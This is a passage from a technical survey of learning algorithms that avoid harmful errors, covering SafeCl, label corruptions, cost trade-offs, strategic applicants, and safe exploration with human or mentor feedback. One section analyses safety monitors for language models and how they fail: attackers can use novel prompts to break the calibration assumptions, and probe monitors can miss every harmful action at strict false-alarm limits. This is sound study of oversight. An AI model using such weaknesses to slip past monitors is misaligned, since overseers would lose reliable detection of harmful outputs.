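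*Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (2026), by Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, introduces a general model of this problem. An adversary sees a random sample and adds any number of correctly labelled examples, and the learner cannot tell which examples are original. Johny (2026), in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, reports a later proof by Mehrotra that, for some classes, such additions raise the best achievable error by a logarithmic factor.

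Johny shows that the closure algorithm is immune to an adversary's correctly labeled additions. For SafeCl, this follows because additional correct negatives can only enlarge the safe set, which never contains a positive while the labels are correct and the problem is realizable. SafeCl errs exactly on the true negatives outside the safe set, so the additions cannot increase the number of such inputs. This argument doesn't depend on any property of the sample, so it holds even if the adversary chooses the additions after seeing the sample.

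For an intersection-closed class of VC dimension d, the closure algorithm's expected error after n random examples is at most (21d + 34)/n, however many correct examples the adversary adds. Swapping the labels gives the same bound on SafeCl's false alarm rate for union-closed classes. With two gauges and 10,000 random readings, the bound is about 1.2%. An operator can therefore order extra inspections of any machine, for any reason, without weakening the bound.

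Johny also shows that the usual measures of a class do not determine whether it incurs the logarithmic penalty. Two classes can both have VC dimension 2 and Littlestone dimension 2, yet only one incurs the penalty.

### Replayed labels

Some wrong labels do not harm SafeCl either, such as those in the replay game described earlier, which come from the learner's own past classifiers. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* gives the practical example of content-moderation systems that treat an older model's decisions as correct.

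Halving can discard the true concept after one replay. In one example, the first machine's true threshold is 62 degrees, but the first classifier predicts negative up to 68 degrees.

1. A reading of 68 arrives with its true label, positive. Halving keeps the thresholds from 60 to 67.
2. A reading of 66 arrives with the label that the first classifier gave it, negative. Halving keeps only 66 and 67.

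The true threshold is gone, and halving now misses every fault from 63 to 67 degrees.

SafeCl uses only negative labels on inputs that it currently predicts as positive. It never changes a prediction from negative to positive, so all its earlier classifiers also predicted positive on those inputs. A negative label on such an input cannot be a replay, so it must be true. Every label that enters N is therefore correct, and the guarantee against misses and the bound on false positives still hold.

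The version-space rule lacks this protection because it relies on positive labels. Suppose exactly one state is faulty, and the rule raises a precautionary alarm on a healthy state A. If that prediction is fed back as a positive label, the only remaining hypothesis is that A is the faulty state, and the rule misses the real fault.

SafeCl's protection covers only its own past predictions. If the replayed labels come from an older, less cautious model, one of that model's false negatives can enter N, and SafeCl will keep it.

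## What the guarantee is worth when a wrong prediction does harm

SafeCl makes no false negatives and a limited number of false positives. Whether that prevents harm depends on what people do after a positive prediction. If they raise an alarm, the harmful error is usually a false negative, which SafeCl never makes. But if they treat the prediction as permission to go ahead, false positives do the harm, and SafeCl can make as many of those as the diameter allows.

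### One mixture, two meanings of "positive"

A plant dissolves an additive in a solvent at whole-number concentrations from 1 to 100 grams per litre. The mixture can explode at or above some unknown concentration in this range, or at none of these concentrations, so there are 101 possible concepts.

Suppose the classifier screens mixtures for danger, so a positive label means "dangerous". SafeCl clears a mixture only if its concentration is no higher than that of a mixture already found harmless. It never clears a dangerous mixture, and it raises at most 100 false alarms.

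If the classifier gives permission, positive means "go ahead" and the negative labels come from dangerous mixtures. SafeCl permits every concentration until the first accident, and after that refuses only concentrations at least as high as one that has already proved dangerous. It still makes no false negatives, but that now means only that it never refuses a safe mixture.

Here are both versions on the same six batches, when the danger starts at 60 grams per litre:

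| Concentration | Truth | Positive = "dangerous" | Positive = "go ahead" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | dangerous | alarm | permits, accident |
| 50 | harmless | false alarm | permits |
| 70 | dangerous | alarm | permits, accident |
| 40 | harmless | clears | permits |
| 55 | harmless | false alarm | permits |
| 65 | dangerous | alarm | permits, accident |

The second version causes 100 accidents in the worst case, when every concentration is dangerous and the batches arrive from highest to lowest concentration.

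If positive has to mean "go ahead", the closure algorithm is the rule that prevents accidents. It permits a mixture only when past harmless mixtures force the conclusion that this one is harmless too. Its decisions are exactly those SafeCl makes when positive means "dangerous". It can make up to 100 needless refusals, and it learns from them only if somebody tests the refused mixtures.

For concentrations, the diameter is 100 whichever outcome is called positive, but in other classes this choice also changes the number of errors. Suppose the plant combines ten ingredients, and a mixture is dangerous if it contains at least one unstable ingredient. This is the same class as in the example of the machine with warning lights, so SafeCl raises at most ten false alarms if positive means "dangerous".

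If positive means "go ahead", SafeCl can cause 1,023 accidents, one for every possible mixture. This happens when all ten ingredients are unstable and the mixtures arrive from largest to smallest. Each earlier mixture contains an ingredient that the new one lacks. Those ingredients could explain every earlier accident, so SafeCl permits the new mixture.

### Ruling out both errors

An operator may want to avoid both accidents and needless refusals. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) studies a learner that may answer "I don't know" and then sees the correct label, but whose other answers must all be right. With ten ingredients, the same sequence of mixtures forces this learner to answer "I don't know" 1,023 times, because each new mixture could be harmless or dangerous. Tolerating false alarms reduces this number to ten.

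A learner can also use "I don't know" to reduce the false alarms without risking a miss. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum, in *Trading off Mistakes and Don’t-Know Predictions*, give an algorithm for "or" rules that works as follows on the ingredients:

1. If the mixture contains an ingredient known to be unstable, raise the alarm.
2. If all its ingredients are known to be stable, clear it.
3. Otherwise, count the ingredients whose status is unknown. If there is one, answer "I don't know". If there are more, raise the alarm.

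Each false alarm shows that at least two more ingredients are stable, so there are at most five false alarms. Each "I don't know" settles whether one ingredient is stable, so a learner that raises M false alarms answers "I don't know" at most 10 − 2M times. If sending a mixture to the laboratory is less bad than a false alarm, this learner's worst case is always better than SafeCl's ten false alarms. Sayedi and colleagues count all mistakes together, but this algorithm's mistakes are all false alarms, so it is safe in the sense used here.

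### What a miss has to cost

Let a miss cost C times as much as a false alarm, with C at least 1, and let there be n possible concentrations. SafeCl's worst case is n false alarms. The halving algorithm's worst case is ⌊log₂(n + 1)⌋ misses. SafeCl therefore has the cheaper worst case when

C > n / ⌊log₂(n + 1)⌋.

For 100 concentrations, the break-even ratio is about 17. At the truck contest's ratio of 50, SafeCl does at most as much harm as 100 false alarms, while halving can do as much harm as 300.

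Halving is a weak baseline, though, because it ignores how much more harm a miss does than a false alarm. A learner that sees every label and accepts one miss needs at most 13 false alarms on the same 100 concentrations. If a miss is as harmful as 50 false alarms, the total harm is equivalent to at most 63 false alarms. Sayedi and colleagues compare this kind of trade to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall. With one egg, you have to try the floors one at a time, but with two, the first egg can skip floors, so about √(2n) drops are enough for n floors. In their model, allowing one mistake cuts the number of "I don't know" answers from |F| − 1 to about √(2|F|) for any finite class F.

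Let m be SafeCl's FP-complexity, and suppose a false alarm adds 1 to a learner's loss and a miss adds C. If C is at least m, no deterministic learner has a smaller worst-case loss than SafeCl on any class. An adversary can give another learner m inputs on which SafeCl raises m false alarms. If the learner raises an alarm every time, its loss is also m. If it predicts negative on one of them, the adversary can make that input positive, because some concept labels it positive and all the earlier inputs negative. The learner's loss is then at least C.

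For concentrations, m equals n, and this condition is exact. If C is below n, a learner can beat SafeCl by raising no alarm at 1 gram per litre and following SafeCl everywhere else. If the label shows that 1 gram per litre is dangerous, then every concentration is, so the learner incurs a loss of C for the miss and makes no further errors. If 1 gram per litre is safe, at most n − 1 false alarms remain.

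| Possible concentrations | SafeCl's false alarms | Halving's misses | SafeCl beats halving if C exceeds | No learner beats SafeCl if C is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 | 15 |
| 100 | 100 | 6 | 17 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9 | 111 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 19 | 52,632 | 1,000,000 |

With ten ingredients, m is only 10, so SafeCl is the best choice even when a wrong prediction does only moderate harm. For boxes with ten features and a margin of 0.1, m is 201. For half-spaces with the same features and margin, m is at least 642 and could be far higher, so the operator has little guidance.

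Between these extremes, the operator can set a fixed limit on the number of false alarms plus C times the number of misses. Littlestone and Long's optimal algorithm can handle this constraint.

All of this assumes that the labels are correct and the class is the right one. If a miss does enough harm to justify using SafeCl, any failure of those assumptions can also do serious harm. If C is 1,000, a single miss caused by a wrong label does as much harm as every false alarm SafeCl could raise on 1,000 concentrations.

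### What a cap on the total leaves open

The diameter limits how many false positives SafeCl makes in total, but not the share of inputs it gets wrong in any given month. If harmless batches arrive in increasing order of concentration, every one causes a false alarm.

The errors can also come late. Suppose the danger starts at 60 grams per litre and the plant runs for ten years at concentrations of up to 20. SafeCl raises at most 20 false alarms in that time, perhaps all in the first month. Then the recipe changes and concentrations rise, making 39 more false alarms possible. Like any mistake bound, this one doesn't limit when the last error occurs, although Li, Littman and Walsh note that the share of wrong answers must eventually approach zero.

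It is usually impossible to tell from SafeCl's stored labels whether it has made its last false positive. In this example, danger starts at 60 grams per litre, so no more false positives are possible once 59 has proved harmless. But the stored labels would be the same if danger started at 90. An observer who also knew that 60 was dangerous could tell that no more false positives were possible, but SafeCl does not use positive labels.

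A late error in an alarm system causes an unnecessary inspection, but a late error in a system that grants permission causes an accident after years without one. In that case, even a guarantee of at most one accident may be too weak.

A finite cap on false alarms can also be too large to be useful. For half-spaces with 20 features and a margin of 0.1, an adversary can force about 149,000 false alarms. A plant that makes one batch a day would need more than 400 years to make that many batches, so the bound allows an alarm on every harmless one. SafeCl would still be safe in the formal sense, but its alarms would do little to separate harmful batches from harmless ones, and operators may well switch it off.

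### When people respond to the classifier

False positives do more damage when people change themselves to satisfy a classifier. *PAC Learning with Improvements*, by Attias and colleagues, studies this in loan approvals, where applicants can genuinely improve a little, for example by paying off expensive debts.

Suppose people with a credit score of at least 600 are good borrowers, and anyone can raise their score by up to 20 points. The lender has to publish a cutoff without knowing that good borrowers start at 600.

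- *A cutoff of 590* wrongly approves scores from 590 to 599. Applicants with scores from 570 to 589 can now move into that range too and stop there, so 30 scores can lead to bad loans instead of ten.
- *A cutoff of 615* causes no errors. Everyone who reaches 615 is a good borrower, and good borrowers with scores from 600 to 614 can all reach it.
- *A cutoff of 625* is too cautious, because good borrowers with scores from 600 to 604 cannot reach it.

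Caution therefore adds no error in this model as long as the cutoff is at most 20 points too high. A finite sample can be enough to bring the error to zero, whereas an ordinary learner can only make its error small. A good borrower with a score of 602 might consider their extra effort an error, but it isn't counted as one in this model.

Attias and colleagues also ran experiments on three real datasets and a synthetic one. Models trained with a stricter penalty for false positives sometimes began with higher error rates, but their errors fell quickly, in some cases to zero, as people's capacity to improve grew.

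Sharma and Sun show that an online learner can fail completely if it ignores these responses. In a small version of their example, an unqualified applicant can move to any of five profiles, exactly one of which is unqualified. Each of the five concepts labels a different profile unqualified. Any given profile is therefore approved by four of the five concepts, so a majority vote approves every profile. The applicant moves to the unqualified one and is approved.

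The learner finds out that it made a mistake and that the applicant's original profile was bad, but not where the applicant went. All five concepts already label the original profile bad, so the learner cannot eliminate any of them. If similar applicants keep arriving, it makes the same mistake every time, so the halving algorithm's logarithmic bound no longer holds.

To fix this, they require a larger majority for approval. If each applicant can reach at most Δ other profiles, the learner approves a profile only when at least Δ/(Δ + 1) of the surviving concepts approve it. Here Δ is 5, so the threshold is 5/6. Only 4/5 of the concepts approve each profile, so the learner rejects them all and the applicant keeps their current profile.

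When an applicant moves to a bad profile, the learner discards every concept that approves all the approved profiles within the applicant's reach. Those concepts must be wrong, because one of these profiles was bad. There are at most Δ such profiles, and at most 1/(Δ + 1) of the surviving concepts oppose each one, so the learner discards at least 1/(Δ + 1) of the surviving concepts. The learner therefore makes at most (Δ + 1) ln|F| mistakes in total. On some graphs, an adversary can force any deterministic learner to make at least Δ − 1 mistakes.

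This vote is less strict than the closure algorithm and can approve a bad profile, but its bound grows only with the logarithm of |F|. *Online Learning with Improving Agents* (2026) extends the online problem to more than two labels.

Caution helps here because applicants' improvements are real. If applicants can only fake a better profile, meeting a strict cutoff does not make them good borrowers. Sharma and Sun point out that if everyone can imitate every profile, approving even one profile lets in every bad applicant.

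### Monitors that limit a rate

Monitors for language models can make the same two errors, but their guarantees usually take a different form. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that receives a safety score at each step of a model's output, for example from a second model trained to recognise harmful text. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as the score falls below a threshold.

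The operator sets the threshold with a calibration set of outputs whose correct labels are known. To limit misses, the operator chooses a tolerated probability ε and takes the lowest threshold for which

(misses in the calibration set + 1) / (n₀ + 1) ≤ ε,

where n₀ is the number of unsafe outputs in the set. On average over possible calibration sets, the monitor then misses at most a share ε of unsafe outputs. A stricter version keeps the miss rate within ε for all but a small share of calibration sets, but it generally needs more data.

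Because of the added 1, this method can never guarantee zero misses. With ε = 1%, it needs at least 99 unsafe examples, even if the monitor catches all of them. With 999 examples, it allows nine misses in the calibration set. In use, the guarantee allows an average of 100 misses for every 10,000 unsafe outputs the monitor sees.

The operator can limit false alarms in the same way, but again only as a rate. At 1%, a monitor may raise 1,000 false alarms on 100,000 harmless outputs, and the count keeps growing as it checks more. SafeCl can never raise more than 1,000 false alarms on 1,000 concentrations.

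The two guarantees also fail for different reasons. Calibration requires future outputs to resemble the calibration set statistically, and an attacker can prevent this by inventing new kinds of prompts. SafeCl allows any sequence of inputs, but it needs a concept class that contains the correct labelling. Schirmer and colleagues treat the safety label as partly random even when the output is fixed, and under that assumption no concept can label every output correctly.

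These monitors also raise many false alarms when the limit on misses is strict. Schirmer and colleagues found this in tests on mathematical problems, where "unsafe" meant a wrong answer, though misses stayed within the chosen limit. How many harmful outputs a monitor catches also depends on the quality of its score. When they limited false alarms instead, the monitor caught nearly all harmful outputs on a dataset for which its scoring model had been specially trained, but fewer than 80% on another dataset with a general-purpose scoring model.

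*Conformal decision theory*, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses to oversee AI systems, removes the assumption about the distribution. Its guarantee limits the average loss over a long run, so a limit of 1% still permits ten failures in a row if enough successes follow.

A good score does not ensure useful alarms either. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of monitors that read a model's internal activations, notes that earlier work had found this problem at low false-alarm rates. Suppose every harmful action scores as more suspicious than exactly 99% of harmless ones. The monitor then scores 99% on the usual measure of ranking. But if the operator tolerates false alarms on only 0.1% of harmless actions, the threshold must be set above every harmful action's score, and the monitor catches none of them.

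## When the cautious choice reveals no label

When a mechanic inspects the machine after every alarm, SafeCl receives a label exactly when it makes the cautious prediction. In many other applications, the cautious choice reveals no label. A plant that refuses to make a mixture never learns whether it would have exploded, and a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. As in apple tasting, only one of the two predictions reveals a label, but in these applications it is the prediction that can do harm.

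### The deadlock

Let positive mean "dangerous", so a negative prediction means going ahead. Suppose a learner starts with a set N of inputs known to be harmless. It goes ahead only on inputs in the safe set S_F(N), and it receives a label only when it goes ahead. If the problem is realizable and every concept labels every input, the learner never learns anything:

1. The learner goes ahead on x only if x is in S_F(N).
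2. The true concept labels everything in S_F(N) negative, so the label on x is negative.
3. Adding a member of the safe set to N does not change the safe set.
4. The safe set is therefore the same in the next round, and in every round after that.

Suppose the danger starts at 60 grams per litre, but the plant knows only that 20 is harmless. It will refuse concentrations from 21 to 59 however many batches it makes. If it starts with no labels, it will never make a batch.

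No learner that rules out all harm can ever leave the safe set it started with, S_F(N), whatever rule it uses. Suppose a learner goes ahead on an input x outside S_F(N) for the first time. All the labels it has received until then are negative labels on members of S_F(N). Since x is outside that set, some concept labels N negative and x positive. This concept also labels all of S_F(N) negative, so it fits every label the learner has received. If it is the true concept, going ahead on x does harm. To get any further, the learner must either accept some risk of harm or get information that does not come from going ahead.

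### Random trials

*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) simulates a bank that breaks even when borrowers repay 70% of its loans. The bank lends only above some credit score, fits a model to the repayments of the applicants it accepts, and then uses the model to set a new rule. The new rule was essentially useless when the initial cutoff was 650 or more, on a scale from 300 to 820, and more data did not help.

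They also prove that if a bank's cutoff starts too strict and its updates never admit anyone the old cutoff refused, the bank never reaches the best cutoff. Learning methods that change only after an error on their own data behave this way whenever they fit that data perfectly.

Kilbertus and colleagues propose accepting applicants at every score with some probability above zero. The bank can then correct for the uneven sampling by giving more weight to outcomes from groups it rarely accepts. The researchers note that complete randomization would be unethical in some settings, such as a court releasing defendants by coin flip, but even a small probability of acceptance is enough in principle.

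A bank can absorb a few defaults, but the same kind of error at a plant can cause an explosion. If the plant tries one in every 100 of the batches it would otherwise refuse, and half of the batches it tries are dangerous, it can expect one explosion for every 200 batches it would have refused.

### Readings instead of yes or no

The deadlock proof assumes yes-or-no labels. A numerical reading can show how close the learner is to danger before anything goes wrong.

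Suppose a sensor gives a safety reading for each batch, and a mixture is harmless as long as its reading is at least 1. The reading is 50 at 10 grams per litre and 40 at 20 grams per litre. If the plant's operators know that the reading falls in a straight line, they can work out the reading at every concentration, and find that it reaches 1 at 59 grams per litre and 0 at 60. If they had only the label "harmless" for each of the two batches, they would not know whether any concentration above 20 was harmless.

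A weaker assumption also works. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, assume only a known limit L on how fast the reading can change with distance. If the reading at one point is g, every point within distance (g − 1)/L of it is harmless.

With L = 2, the reading of 40 at 20 grams per litre clears everything up to 39. A batch at 39 gives a reading of 21, which clears everything up to 49. Further batches extend the range to 54, 56, 57 and 58. The range stops at 58 because the reading there is 2, which is too low to clear 59.

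Real readings contain noise, so Murali and colleagues use the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the reading itself. They guarantee that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never enters an unsafe state. Their intended application is a Mars rover, which must also be able to reach a place newly judged safe and return without crossing unsafe ground. On simulated grids and real Martian terrain data, their method found nearly three times as many safe states as an earlier method, with no safety violations. It needs a starting set of states known to be safe, and it cannot cross a dangerous strip to reach safe ground on the other side.

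### SABRE: labels on request

The simplest way out of the deadlock is to ask someone whether the input is safe instead of trying it. People who judge safety usually answer yes or no, so their answer can serve as the label. If the plant sends every refused mixture to a laboratory, the learner gets a label even when it refuses.

*Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022) applies this idea to reinforcement learning, in which a learner acts in a sequence of states and tries to collect as much reward as possible. Its example is a robot that learns to vacuum a house without falling down the stairs. The robot works in episodes of H steps, and between episodes its owner can review the states it has seen and label any action in them as safe or unsafe.

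The labels can cover actions the robot did not take. If it passes the top of the stairs and turns away, the owner can later label "go forward" there as unsafe. The robot then gets a positive label without falling, which was impossible in the deadlock.

The SABRE algorithm keeps a version space of safety concepts. For each action, the region of disagreement is the set of states where these concepts disagree about whether the action is safe. A policy is a rule that chooses an action in every state. The robot may follow only policies whose actions every concept in the version space labels safe, or a fallback policy known to be safe, such as "don't move".

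SABRE then works in H rounds:

1. It fixes the set of policies currently known to be safe.
2. It uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find a policy in this set that is as likely as possible to reach the region of disagreement. The reward for this search is 1 in that region and 0 elsewhere.
3. It runs this policy for a number of episodes and requests the missing labels for the states it saw.
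4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 several times before it updates the set of safe policies.

After round h, the learner has enough information about the first h actions of any safe policy, except in states that such policies rarely reach. After the last round, SABRE searches for the policy with the highest real reward among those known to be safe.

A simpler learner would pursue the real reward from the start, switching to the fallback and asking for a label whenever it was unsure. Bennett and colleagues point out that this learner has no reason to visit the places where it would learn most from a label, and that nothing limits how many labels it requests.

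### What SABRE guarantees

SABRE never takes an unsafe action during training. This holds with certainty because the true concept is always in the version space, which is also why the version-space rule never misses a positive. The proof holds even if the reinforcement learning algorithm works poorly, as long as it stays within the permitted policies.

Only the claim about reward is probabilistic. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy earns a reward within ε of the best safe policy's. The number of episodes needed grows at least in proportion to 1/ε, but the number of labels grows only with powers of log(1/ε), so higher accuracy requires much more driving but relatively few extra labels from the owner.

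The label bound also depends on the disagreement coefficient, which measures how widely concepts can disagree even when each is nearly right. If exactly one of n equally likely states is unsafe, any two concepts differ on only two states, but together the concepts disagree about every state, so the coefficient is n/2. With 1,000 states, the coefficient is 500 and the bound contains its square, 250,000, even though 1,000 labels would be enough to classify every state. SABRE remains safe here, but its label bound is too large to be useful for this class. SafeCl also does badly on it.

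Bennett and colleagues tested SABRE on a simulated task with four actions and five steps per episode. One path gave high rewards but little information about safety, and another gave low rewards but more information. Over 7,000 episodes, SABRE first took the low-reward path and then switched to a nearly optimal policy. It requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered and took no unsafe actions. A standard algorithm that ignored safety reached a similar reward sooner but took many unsafe actions. The task is tiny, and Bennett and colleagues describe it as a proof of concept.

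### When no fallback is safe

The assumption that every state has a safe fallback is strong. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object that a car travelling at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall has no safe action left. The learner has to avoid reaching such states.

Their algorithm replaces the fallback with a known conservative policy, such as driving slowly at constant speed, that keeps the state from changing much in one step. The further the learner departs from this policy, the more the state can change in one step. The algorithm uses this limit on the change to estimate pessimistically how safe the rest of the episode will be, and allows an action only if the estimate is good enough.

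It also needs a statistical model in which the chance of a "safe" label depends on a weighted sum of known features. In return, Wachi and colleagues can handle unknown, random transitions between states without a universal fallback. But they guarantee only that every action in an episode is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, whereas SABRE guarantees safety with certainty.

The objection applies to SafeCl too. SafeCl's fallback is the alarm, and a correct alarm one metre from the wall prevents nothing.

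### Requests when no concept is always right

SABRE also depends on a class that contains the true concept. Gangrade, Kag and colleagues (2021), in *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback*, drop this assumption. They consider a device such as a smart speaker that can classify an input itself or pass it to an accurate but expensive model on a server. It sees the correct label only when it passes the input on. (They contrast this with earlier work by Cortes and colleagues, in which the learner sees a label only when it does not abstain. That is the arrangement that produces the deadlock.)

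Like the learner, each classifier in the class may pass an input on instead of answering. The learner is compared with the classifier that makes no mistakes and passes on the fewest inputs. It discards any classifier it has seen make a mistake. When the remaining classifiers disagree, it passes the input on with a small probability p and otherwise follows one of those that give an answer. With a lower p, the learner passes on fewer inputs but takes longer to discard bad classifiers.

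Over T rounds, this learner can make about T^μ mistakes while making about T^(1−μ) more requests than its competitor, for any μ between 0 and 1. Gangrade and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on both exponents, even when the inputs are random. If we ignore factors that depend on the class, the learner can make about 1,000 mistakes with 1,000 extra requests over a million rounds, or about 32 mistakes with 32,000 extra requests.

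By contrast, Li, Littman and Walsh's "knows what it knows" learner makes no mistakes, provided that its hypothesis class contains the true function. Without that assumption, these bounds on the number of mistakes grow with T. Such growth may be acceptable for a smart speaker, but not where a single mistake can be fatal.

### Asking a mentor

A learner can make many mistakes and still do little harm if each mistake is nearly harmless. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) build on this idea in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. In each round, the learner receives an input and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor what to do and does it.

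An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened before. The product of all the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout the run. This product can be far lower than the average payoff. A learner that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe in all of them.

The learner never observes payoffs, because no one can observe the probability of an accident that did not happen. Its regret is the mentor's chance of finishing the run without an accident minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds in which the learner asks for help to tend to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

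Local generalization is the assumption that advice carries over between similar inputs. Using the mentor's action for x′ on x, instead of the mentor's action for x, changes the payoff by at most L times the distance between x and x′. With L = 1 and a distance of 0.001, this substitution changes the chance of survival in that round by at most 0.1 percentage points.

### Why a mentor is not enough

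Even with this assumption, the problem is impossible in general. Plaut and colleagues divide the inputs between 0 and 1 into many equal sections, and in each section one of two actions is right. An adversary chooses the right action separately for each section, so advice about one section is no help in the others. Each wrong action does little harm because the sections are narrow, but the harms compound.

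With a million random inputs, 10,000 sections, L = 1 and a learner that asks 1,000 times, the learner gets no advice in at least 9,000 sections. It has to guess there and is wrong in about 450,000 rounds. Each wrong action carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the learner has about a 0.001% chance of surviving the run, while the mentor is certain to survive.

Without local generalization, a learner that makes few requests can't reliably avoid catastrophe, even with a very simple class. Suppose the mentor takes action 1 in a single hidden section and action 0 everywhere else, and any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. With a million random inputs, about 31,600 sections and 1,000 requests, the learner finds the hidden section with a probability of at most about 3%. If it doesn't, catastrophe is nearly certain, because about 32 inputs fall in that section. This is the same problem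 as in the example with one faulty state. SafeCl would avoid catastrophe here, but only by asking in nearly every section.

### When asking works

The adversary in the first argument needs a class with unlimited complexity. Plaut and colleagues show that the learner can succeed if it knows a class that contains the mentor's policy, and one of two conditions holds:

- The class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth. In each round the adversary chooses a distribution instead of an exact input, and the distribution cannot put too much probability on any small region.
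- The class has finite Littlestone dimension. The adversary may then choose any inputs.

Ordinary online learning is possible under the same two conditions. Their algorithm combines an ordinary learner with a test for unfamiliar inputs:

1. A standard method called Hedge keeps a weight for each policy in a finite set that approximates the class. It chooses a policy at random, favouring those with higher weights.
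2. In a small random share of rounds, the learner asks the mentor and lowers the weight of every policy that disagrees.
3. In the other rounds, it looks for an earlier input, close to the current one, on which the mentor took the action that the chosen policy now recommends. If there is one, it takes the action. If not, it asks.

Hedge limits how often the learner differs from the mentor, and the familiarity test limits how much harm each difference can do. For inputs with n features, the regret shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(2n+1)), and the share of rounds with a request shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(4n+2)).

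A learner can also succeed without the two conditions. Thresholds between 0 and 1 have infinite Littlestone dimension, but Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm for such cases that works on any inputs. The learner divides the line into short intervals, asks once in each interval it encounters, and repeats that answer for later inputs there. After it has used an interval for long enough, it splits the interval in half and asks again. Errors can occur only in an interval that contains the threshold, and they do little harm because the interval is short.

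This algorithm's bound has explicit constants. For thresholds with L = 1 and one choice of its settings, it gives the following:

| Planned rounds | Rounds with a request, at most | Added chance of catastrophe, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50% | 4% |
| 1,000,000 | 16% | 0.4% |
| 100,000,000 | 5% | 0.04% |

Both figures fall as the planned run gets longer because the learner sets the length of its intervals at the start according to T. It does not become safer as a single run goes on. A learner that plans for a longer run asks more questions in total, so it can face less total risk over more rounds.

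The learner always adds some chance of catastrophe to the mentor's own risk. If the mentor would cause a catastrophe in 5% of runs, a learner with a regret of 0.4 percentage points may do so in 5.4%. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application altogether if no nearly safe mentor exists for it.

### Actions that cannot be undone

In the mentor model, the learner's only aim is to avoid catastrophe. Learners usually also have a task to do, and an early action can determine what is possible later. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrate this with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, where one of two actions leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. A learner that can find out which is which only by trying must choose without any information, and it cannot undo the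 choice.

Much of the earlier theory avoids this problem by returning the learner to the start after each episode or by assuming that it can recover from any mistake. Some definitions of regret also obscure the problem by evaluating the learner only on the states it reaches. A learner stuck in Hell then counts as optimal, since no action there is better than any other. Plaut and colleagues instead run the mentor and the learner separately from the same start and compare their total rewards. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the learner to Hell, the regret is T − 1, nearly the largest possible.

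An algorithm of the same kind, which requests the mentor's advice when the state is unfamiliar, provably makes both the average loss per step and the share of steps with a request tend to zero. Local generalization now applies to transitions, so the mentor's advice must lead to similar probabilities for the next state when given in similar states. The learner's small departures from the mentor then add up to a small total probability R of ending up on a different course. The learner can lose at most 1 per step, so its total loss over T steps is at most about T·R, and its average loss tends to zero because R does.

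Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only finite sets of states, where a learner can eventually ask about every one. This one allows infinitely many states, but both averages shrink slowly, like T^(−1/(2n+2)) for T steps and n features, ignoring constants and logarithms. At that rate, they reach 1% after 100 million steps with one feature. With ten features, they are still about 53% after a million steps and take 10⁴⁴ steps to reach 1%.

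Plaut and colleagues write that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Its rates are one obstacle. Another is that it has to measure the distance between states perfectly, which amounts to recognising every unfamiliar situation, and they call this a major open problem. The learner does not request help when a dangerous state looks familiar.

### The methods beside SafeCl

| Method | What it assumes | Who supplies the labels | Harm |
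|---|---|---|---|
| SafeCl | true concept in the class; raising the alarm is harmless | whoever checks the alarms | none |
| Numerical readings | limit on how fast safety can change; safe starting set | a sensor, after each action | none, with high probability |
| SABRE | true concept in the class; fallback safe in every state | a person, between episodes | none |
| Mentor, catastrophe only | mentor's policy in a known class; similar inputs allow similar actions | the mentor, during the run | small, beyond the mentor's own |
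| Mentor, irreversible actions | as above, with similar consequences in similar states | the mentor, during the run | small average loss relative to the mentor |

Syed and colleagues' search system makes its own labels from clicks. In SABRE and the mentor models, a person has to judge an action the learner has not tried, and the guarantee is no better than that judgement.

SafeCl and SABRE, the two methods that guarantee no harm with certainty, both rely on a concept class, and they fail in the same way when the class or a label is wrong. If no concept fits SABRE's labels, every policy counts as safe under its definition, because no concept remains that could rule one out. Similarly, SafeCl predicts negative for every input when no concept fits its past negative labels.

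The mentor methods allow some harm from the start and do not need a concept of what is dangerous. They do require that the mentor's policy belong to a known class and that distance be a reliable sign of danger. For the plant, the risk of copying the mentor's choice from a nearby concentration would have to rise gradually with the difference in concentration. If a mixture is harmless at 59 grams per litre and explodes at 60, an input that looks familiar can be fatal, and the learner needs either a much larger L or a class that determines exactly which mixtures are safe.
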